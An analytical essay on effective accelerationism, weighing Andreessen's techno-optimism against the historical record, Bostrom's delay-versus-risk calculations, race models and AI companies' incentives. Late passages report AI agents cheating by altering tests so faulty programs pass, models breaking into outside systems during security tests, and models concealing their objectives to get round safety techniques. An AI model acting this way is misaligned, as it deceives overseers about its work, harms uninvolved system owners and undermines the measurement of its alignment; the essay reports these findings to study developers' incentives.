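In practice, though, Andreessen makes it hard for a technology to fail his test. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. If progress is good because of its results, bad results should be able to change that judgment, but someone who answers every harm by proposing more technology never has to count a harm against it.

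### How other AI executives write about technology

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared the manifesto with what other powerful people in AI had published. The "doctrine" of the title is excessive trust in technology to solve complicated social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 executives and investors, collected 32 of their texts and chose 14 for analysis, two by each of seven authors. The seven included Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. The texts date from 2017 to 2025.

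The method was to label individual sentences. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets one label for utopianism and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave the more central ones double weight, and totaled them into a score for the doctrine and a score against it. A text's "adherence" is the score for the doctrine minus the score against it. Its "balance" is the smaller score divided by the sum of both, and runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33.

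The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the spread was wide. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 texts described a utopian future and treated technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks and then turned to managing them or explaining them away, often by proposing more technology. The texts became more polarised after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pérez-Urbina also found a milder optimism in texts by Amodei and by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who expect great things from AI but rely on laws and institutions to steer it.

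This is decent evidence that Andreessen does not speak for the whole industry. It is weaker evidence of a trend because, as Pérez-Urbina points out, each author contributed only two texts, often written for different audiences. The scoring also has problems. Refuting a criticism of AI raises a text's score for the doctrine even when the refutation is correct, so the score doesn't distinguish excessive trust in technology from justified trust. Pérez-Urbina also found no acknowledgment of concerns in the manifesto, although Andreessen concedes there that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people, before arguing that abundance more than makes up for it. Whether his optimism is excessive depends on the historical record he appeals to.

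### The record and who deserves credit for it

The historical record of progress is very good. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before they turned five, and now fewer than four in a hundred do. Global life expectancy was about 30 years then and is about 73 today. In 1990, more than four in ten people lived in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices. By 2025, about one in ten did. Anyone who proposes to slow technology down in general has to explain why these improvements would have happened despite a slowdown.

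It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from technology alone. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet the disease was still killing people in the 1970s. Eradicating it required both the vaccine and a World Health Organization (WHO) campaign to find and contain every outbreak, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

Economic growth alone explains less than Andreessen suggests. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in life expectancy worldwide between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from measures such as vaccination, insecticides and sanitation, which let people in poor countries live longer at the same income. A 2024 study led by the WHO credited vaccination with 40 per cent of the fall in infant deaths over the previous fifty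 years. Such estimates can change substantially. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936 to clean water, but other economists later reanalysed the data and found a much smaller effect.

Politics played a large part in the fall in poverty. Hundreds of millions of people in China escaped extreme poverty after 1978, when the government began letting farmers sell part of their harvest and letting firms compete. Andreessen could fairly call this a victory for markets, but the first gains came from a change in the rules, while farmers still had much the same tools.

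Some progress has consisted of new rights or restrictions. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen counts voting and civil rights among the biggest advances in civilisation, and adds that people have sometimes progressed by giving up a technology, as with asbestos. Leaded petrol, another example, made engines run better but damaged children's brains, and governments had to ban it because drivers and oil companies had little reason to stop using or selling it.

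One of the manifesto's best arguments is that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations create. The rest goes mostly to customers. Nordhaus's finding shows that an inventor's fortune is usually small beside what everyone else gains. However, he worked from figures on profits and productivity, which leave out most harm to bystanders, so leaded petrol could look like a success in those figures.

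So the historical record supports a presumption in favour of new technology, and of the vaccination campaigns and laws that made it work, but it doesn't support treating every attempt to restrict a technology as an attack on progress.

### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen's sharpest claim in the manifesto is that slowing AI causes deaths, and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". Calling it murder goes too far, because murder means killing someone deliberately, and people who want a delay are trying to prevent deaths. If failing to save a stranger were murder, declining to pay for malaria nets would be too. But slowing AI could well cause deaths, and it is possible to work out how much that matters.

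Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so AI would be preventing almost one in three. If AI arrived a year late, 20 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. This loss would occur only once, because after it arrived, AI would save as many people each year as it would have without the delay.

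There are about 8.2 billion people alive. A small increase in the risk of extinction, Δp, costs 8.2 billion × Δp lives on average, so it matches a year's delay when

Δp = 20 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points

Counting only people alive now, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 4.7 per cent, for example, would justify the delay. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by more than 2.4 points.

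The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Increase in extinction risk that equals a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents 20 million deaths a year | 0.24 percentage points |
| AI prevents all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents 2 million deaths a year | 0.02 points |
| AI prevents 20 million, but those people gain 10 years each, while extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.06 points |
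| AI prevents 20 million, and 100 billion future people count as well | 0.02 points |

The calculation doesn't favour either side until someone says how much a delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured this. A person who thinks another year of safety research would lower the risk by a full percentage point should want the delay, but someone who thinks it would make no difference should not, even if they consider the risk enormous. Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their critics is about the size of that reduction.

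It is also unclear how many lives depend on the most advanced AI. Nearly five million children under five still die each year, most of them from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. These children lack clinics, clean water and money. A pause in building larger models would also leave today's medical AI in use. Accelerationists can answer that cures need more than an AI model for biology, because medicine advances along with the industries around it. Hospitals could not have had MRI scanners, for example, before anyone could supply liquid helium in bulk. An AI that could do most kinds of work would speed up every step, unlike a tool that only designs drugs.

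Bostrom, whose warnings about AI helped to inspire the people e/acc mocks, has given the most detailed version of the argument. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

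(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

That comparison allows only two options, launching now or never. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In most of them he assumes that before the launch everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If the project has an 80 per cent chance of going well, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points (a fortieth of 80 per cent), leaving aside the small value of the extra year. But 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people is a rate of about 1 in 130. At that rate, a reduction of 0.6 points would be enough. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but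 puts too many deaths in the first few years, so the models make short delays look more harmful than they are.

Bostrom still reaches a different conclusion from Andreessen. In many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is available and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can test the actual system. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, and expecting life to be much better after AGI is in use shortens it. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

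*Optimal timing for superintelligence* made some of Bostrom's allies angry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called it an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral outlook, which counts only existing people, and that he would not defend it as the correct one.

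### When future generations count

Bostrom (2003) had already compared speed with safety in *Astronomical Waste*, an essay that also counted future people. It begins with what sounds like an extreme case for acceleration. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time. Assuming one such population per century, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10¹³ possible lives.

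He then reverses the conclusion, arguing that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delay, but writers now usually use it for the loss from extinction.

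Future people change the result even if there are only 100 billion of them, roughly as many as have ever lived. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. With 10²³ future people, almost any reduction would justify the delay.

Many people refuse to count possible people in this way. Some think morality is about making people happy, not about creating more people who will be happy. On their view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who die, and people who are never born lose nothing. This position is respectable but has awkward consequences. A policy that ruins the climate in 200 years will also change who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer would not have existed without it. If only existing people count, it is hard to explain how the policy wronged anyone.

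Others accept that future people matter but doubt that anyone can predict what will help them. Economists disagree about what a housing law will do over twenty years, so a forecast covering a billion years deserves very little trust. Few people would accept a ruinous war now because of such a forecast. This is a strong objection to most plans for the distant future, but a weaker one to preventing extinction, because we can predict that if everyone dies this century, there will be no later generations.

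Accelerationists have a third reply, which applies only to AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterward and could settle the galaxies itself. Human extinction would then be a catastrophe for eight billion people but not an astronomical waste. This reply works only if the machines' future would be worth having, which depends on whether they would be conscious and what they would care about.

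### Whether the record applies to AI

In statistics, a reference class is the group of past cases used to make a prediction. A 20-year-old motorcyclist belongs to the class of 20-year-olds, who rarely die, and to the class of motorcyclists, who die more often. An insurer has to decide how much weight to give each. Accelerationists put AI in the class of new technologies, most of which turned out well.

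A critic of e/acc from within effective altruism has argued that technology has been good on average for the people who had it, but often terrible for those who had less of it. European ships and guns did not improve the lives of the people Europeans enslaved. Humans also kill tens of billions of chickens, a less intelligent species, every year. If AI becomes much more capable than humans, humans will be in a similar position.

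Accelerationists can reply that AI is unlike a foreign army because people build it, train it on human writing and sell it to customers who want help. Andreessen also argues from comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. Andreessen expects people to have work for the same reason, however good machines become.

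Comparative advantage means that there are gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but that work was worth less than their feed. The argument also depends on the stronger side trading rather than taking what it wants. Nielsen has a better reason for hope, which is that people still hold a world chess championship even though computers have been far better at the game for years. But a chess computer has no aims outside the game, and companies are now building AI agents to pursue goals in the world.

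The fact that technology has never killed everyone is also weak evidence of how likely it is to do so, because nobody would have survived to observe such a disaster. Near misses are more informative, because people survive to write about them, and the history of nuclear weapons contains several.

Technology's long, good record puts the burden of proof on critics of e/acc. Accelerationists can still seem to apply a double standard, because they sometimes dismiss arguments about AI risk as science fiction and ask for hard evidence, while their own case rests on a generalisation from steam engines and vaccines. Critics can meet part of the burden by pointing out that AI agents make plans, which earlier technologies did not do. But they lack a detailed, tested account of how AI would kill everyone. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why they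 may never have one. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, and if the description is convincing enough, people will act to prevent the disaster. This explanation makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, but it is not a substitute for evidence.

### Destructive power and the direction of progress

Nielsen also doubts that past improvement can continue indefinitely without better safeguards, because the same knowledge that lets people improve the world lets them damage it. In 2011 a single terrorist, Anders Behring Breivik, killed 77 people in Norway, and Nielsen asks how many such a person could kill as technology advances. He worries that scientists will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure, such as one for making a pandemic virus, that lets an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic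 damage to humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. But few in 1900 would have believed that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city, and researchers have already accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier.

Alignment would not solve this problem, because an AI that did exactly as it was told would still be dangerous if it took instructions from a doomsday cult. Nielsen therefore thinks the amount of power an AI system confers matters most, whether or not a human is in charge of it.

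In the 2023 chat, bayeslord responded to such worries by arguing that if a few companies keep powerful AI to themselves, the rest of society stays weak, and anyone who obtains a comparable system can do great harm. Spreading the models widely, he argued, lets everyone's defences improve together. This makes sense for computer security, where programmers can repair a flaw within days of finding it. It works less well for pandemics, because a virus can cross the world in weeks, while vaccines take months to make and longer to distribute. Safety has usually come from experience, as when investigators learned from each air crash how to prevent the next, but people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it.

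Nielsen thinks someone will probably find a recipe for ruin eventually, but he admits that this view rests partly on intuition. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much is still hidden in nature. Even a modest chance of such a discovery would matter, because faster progress brings harmful discoveries sooner along with useful ones.

Buterin proposed d/acc as a way to keep most of the benefits, in an essay published in November 2023, a few weeks after the manifesto. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, which means developing some technologies ahead of others. Nielsen quotes much of the essay. Buterin agrees with Andreessen about a great deal. He thinks that technology's measurable benefits far outweigh its harms, and that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". But he thinks direction matters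 as well as speed. Vaccines and secure software make people harder to attack, while a method for making viruses deadlier makes them easier to attack. A society that develops the first kind of technology sooner will be safer when the second arrives.

His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and, he thinks, helped it stay free and decentralised. He fears that AI could have the opposite effect. A dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and some of them could refuse. With robot soldiers and automated surveillance, a small elite could control a whole country. Like Verdon, he distrusts plans that give a few people great power over AI in the name of safety. Unlike Andreessen, he sees AI as "a new type of mind" that could overtake humans, rather than as just another technology.

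An experiment with charitable funding helps explain why Buterin would rather promote good technologies than suppress bad ones. He had advised a programme in which members of the Ethereum community gave small sums to projects they liked, and those donations decided how a larger fund was divided. He suggested letting people also pay to reduce a project's share, and many members hated the idea. Buterin concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to reward.

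The difficulty with d/acc is telling defensive technologies from offensive ones. Vaccine research can also show someone how to make a virus that evades the vaccine, and an AI that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. The most useful AI systems may be the hardest to classify, since an agent that can do almost any job can also do almost any harmful one. Still, the distinction is often clear enough to act on. For example, filtering the air in schools protects children from infection and is of no use to an attacker.

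A policy of this kind also needs funding. Buterin wrote that "the formula of 'maximize profit'" will not automatically lead in the right directions, but Nielsen observes that he never specified how markets would have to change. Protection against a pandemic benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so companies can't charge for most of its value and tend to provide too little. Andreessen's manifesto leaves the choice among technologies to markets and offers no solution to this problem.

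## Since late 2023: do developers' and investors' incentives allow safe AI?

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not want the profit motive to drive the development of AI, so in 2015 they set it up as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to demand profits. Building large models turned out to need far more money than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing time. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, and four days later it agreed to take him back.

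### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in solidarity. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that Altman return and the board resign. Two of the directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board when he came back.

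Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, thought OpenAI's board had found Altman too hasty. They argued that if a company built to put its mission before profit could not restrain its own chief executive, nobody should rely on AI companies to regulate themselves. Many critics have since drawn the same lesson. Accelerationists also saw a fight over safety, but they sided with Altman. Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" and Verdon wrote that no one would ever trust "doomers" again, as Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

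The fight may not have been about safety. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had the right to fire him but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI had an interest in this finding and never published the full report. Still, a person familiar with the old board's thinking gave Dodds a similar account, saying that the risk of extinction had played little part and that the directors mainly feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision.

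More detail came out in 2026, at the trial of a 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, a former technology chief, said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

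The two explanations are closer than they look, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot oversee safety. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) adds that the structure relied on executives to keep the directors informed. Business Insider reported that she and Toner had already argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied that they did not accept McCauley and Toner's account of events.

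Nobody has shown that the board's decision was about safety, so the crisis is poor evidence that commercial pressure overturned a safety decision. It is better evidence that a board's legal powers have little effect if the staff can leave and a rich partner is ready to hire them. One reason the staff wanted Altman back was financial, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The board also never gave them a convincing explanation, and that failure would have lost it the staff's support in any organisation. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

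In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk argued that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it. OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). A former employee, Rosie Campbell, said OpenAI had turned from research towards products and had dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, including her own. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

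### The argument from incentives

The critics' main argument is about companies' incentives and does not depend on Altman's character. The company that first builds a much better AI system gains customers, investment and the best researchers. Testing the system for another six months costs money and may let a rival release one first. If the system then causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people who never bought it and own no shares in the company, and the company's losses cannot exceed its assets. Each company therefore has a reason to take more risk than the public would accept, and investors have a reason to back the companies that do.

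Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could test its system for six more months. The delay would cost it $20 billion in lost sales and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1 per cent to half a per cent. For society the delay is worth half a per cent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, so the company ought to wait. But its owners can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, so the delay is worth just $5 billion to them, and they will want to release the system now even if their information is perfectly accurate.

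Insurers might close the gap by charging riskier companies more. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors in October 2026 that it may not be able to buy enough coverage. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophe involving AI.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They find e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and say that competition, profit and speed pull AI developers away from safety. They would treat AI as a commons and favour AI tools over systems that act by themselves.

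Their claim about incentives is plausible, but they also argue that an economy devoted to endless growth would train its AI systems to pursue growth. That doesn't follow, because a company that wants to grow can still train a model to refuse a profitable but harmful request. Abolishing the profit motive would not remove the problem either. The Chernobyl reactor was state-owned, and Soviet engineers had known for years about a design flaw that contributed to the explosion.

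### A model of the race

Rivalry alone can make developers careless, even if they would suffer as much as anyone from a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

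A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's strength, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

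- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the follower's average payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − D, which is enough to win. Its average payoff is then about s − D.

The follower is indifferent between these when

s(1 − e) = s − D

Multiplying out the left side gives s − se = s − D, so se = D, and therefore

s = D/e

If D is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety, s = 1. With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.8, the leader chooses s = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it stays back and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would get 0.1 by staying back and 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake, and the leader would have to cut its own safety in response.

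By the same formula, halving the enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5, and doubling the lead as well makes the leader completely safe. Adding teams usually reduces safety, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity of 0.8 and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 0.6.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
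|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 62.5% | 85% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 88% |
| Every team's capability | 75% | 87.5% |

The teams are safest when they don't know any team's strength, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead may already be winning, in which case cutting corners only adds risk. In this example, teams are slightly safer when they know everyone's strength than when they know only their own, but the opposite is true if capability matters much more than risk-taking. AI companies today are closest to the bottom row, since they publish their models' test scores with every release.

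The 75 per cent figure comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast. The model has one race and one prize, while real companies release new systems every few months and can learn from smaller failures. It also has no customers or government. One participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Training from human feedback is an example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. On the other hand, the model leaves out bystanders, so its teams suffer all the harm from a disaster, while real companies would suffer only part of it.

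The model also assumes that finishing first matters enormously. This would be true if a company with better AI could use it to improve its AI faster, so that its lead kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress would speed up by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual increase in productivity is 9 per cent, though this seems to be rising. A small lead therefore probably doesn't grow on its own yet.

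Developers may race anyway if they expect it to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's application to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) says that using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan notes. Someone who believes that and still builds AI may be behaving like the leader in the model, who runs a risk he dislikes because he thinks a rival would otherwise win.

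### The accelerationists' reply

Accelerationists reject this argument because they think companies compete on safety too. A bank will not buy an AI agent that sends money to strangers, and an airline will not buy one that invents flights, so a developer with an unreliable product loses customers to a more careful one. Investors also want safety, because a company loses value if it causes a disaster, and all of its value if it causes human extinction. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that "progress can only be cured by more progress", and accelerationists argue that growth helps to pay for repairing any harm that does occur.

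They also expect competing AI systems to keep one another in check, much as bayeslord expected everyone's defences to improve together if powerful models spread widely. Verdon's main worry about safety rules is that a government might allow only one or two approved systems, and nobody outside could then challenge them when they went wrong or their owners abused them. The OpenAI crisis could support this concern, since a handful of directors briefly tried to decide the future of a leading AI company without explaining themselves.

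Finally, they argue that regulation protects large companies from small ones. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported the bans because they could then sell illegal whisky at high prices. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere AI safety campaigners and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to shield them from new competitors.

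There is good evidence that rules can favour large firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by about 15 per cent. The market also became more concentrated, with Google gaining ground relative to its smaller rivals. A careful law can limit the damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AI is also already expensive enough to keep most newcomers out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic alone had committed to spending $750 billion on computing, far more than any plausible compliance bill.

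### Harms that buyers notice

Competition works fairly well when a defect hurts the customer, shows up quickly and has an obvious cause. Companies that write software with AI find out within days if an agent keeps breaking their programs, and they can switch to another.

Cheating is a useful test, because an agent that cheats can look successful at first. An agent that can't fix a faulty program might, for example, change the test so that the program passes. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results on how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

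| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Accelerationists can point out that the three largest developers' flagship models cheat least in these figures, and that a public tracker lets buyers avoid the others. Critics can point out that developers are still selling models that cheat in more than half of these tests. Google has models near both ends of the table, so a company that can make one model behave well will not necessarily do so for every model it sells. It would help to know whether customers stop using the worst models now that they can see the numbers.

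Even in a market where buyers care intensely about safety, competition can encourage unsafe decisions for years before it discourages them. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus and chose to refit its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the refitted planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing bore these losses only after the market had rewarded it for hurrying and the passengers had died.

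Some victims of AI are not its customers. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The owners of those systems had not chosen to take part in the tests and could not protect themselves by buying from a different AI company.

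### Catastrophes that buyers can't learn from

Investors and customers learn from failures, but a sufficiently rare catastrophe may give them nothing to learn from until it happens. A company whose product had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global disaster each year would have about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Without a disaster, its record would look the same as that of a company whose product carried no such risk. If it had also saved money on precautions, it would be more profitable, and investors would prefer it.

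Before the 2008 financial crisis, the American insurer AIG collected steady fees for covering mortgage investments against default, and for years the business looked excellent. When the defaults came, AIG could not pay, and the US government committed about $180 billion to rescuing it. AIG's managers had strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, as an AI company has to avoid extinction, but such an incentive doesn't help people who underestimate the probability of disaster. It also does little to restrain people who each expect someone else to cause the disaster anyway.

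Customers also have weak incentives to pay for safety. Someone who pays twice as much for a safer model bears all of the extra cost but shares the reduction in risk with eight billion other people. Even a customer who cares deeply about extinction may reasonably decide that one subscription makes no difference.

Buyers would also need to know which model was safer, and this may be getting harder even for developers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

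The argument that AI systems will check one another depends on how bad a single failure would be. If ten companies each run a system with an independent 2 per cent chance of going badly wrong, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one does. That risk is tolerable if the other systems can contain the failure, as they may be able to with a computer virus, but if they can't, it is worse than having only one such system. Competing systems may also fail together, because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. The argument is therefore a reasonable one against letting one company control AI, but it does not show that more competitors make a catastrophe less likely.

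### Political money and philosophical cover

AI investors have also spent heavily to influence the rules that would apply to them. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from the largest AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

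The spending shows that investors expect regulation to cost them money, which would give them a reason to oppose useful rules as well as pointless ones. Their spending also weakens the claim that the market takes care of safety, because if customers already insisted on everything the rules required, complying would cost companies little. Anthropic's donation suggests that the industry isn't united against safety rules, although critics like Andreessen would call the company a bootlegger, meaning that it supports regulation because it stands to profit.

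Molly White, a writer who has long criticised the technology industry, thinks the philosophy serves these interests. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that e/acc and effective altruism both give "a thin philosophical veneer" to the industry's old impulses. She says both can justify almost anything their followers want to do, and both draw attention to a distant superintelligence and away from people AI harms now, such as badly paid data labellers and artists whose work companies use without permission. She asks where to find a billionaire who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their own fortune was indefensible.

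Her question is a good one, because a philosophy that never requires its wealthy followers to make a sacrifice deserves suspicion. In Andreessen's case, e/acc supports more or less what a technology investor would want anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related point to Dodds when he called e/acc "a balm" for highly paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs.

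But the fact that a philosophy is convenient for its supporters doesn't make it wrong, just as Verdon's stake in Extropic doesn't refute his arguments. Convenience also explains Andreessen's support better than it explains how the movement began, in late-night chats with hardly any listeners. White concedes that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of what they earn. Her charge of distraction is weaker still where the same measures, such as outside testing and legal liability, would both help people whom AI harms today and reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

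### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic is the best test of whether a company can resist these pressures. Former OpenAI employees founded it because they thought OpenAI was becoming careless, and its structure is supposed to protect its mission. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Its 2026 filing shows outsiders in detail how this works.

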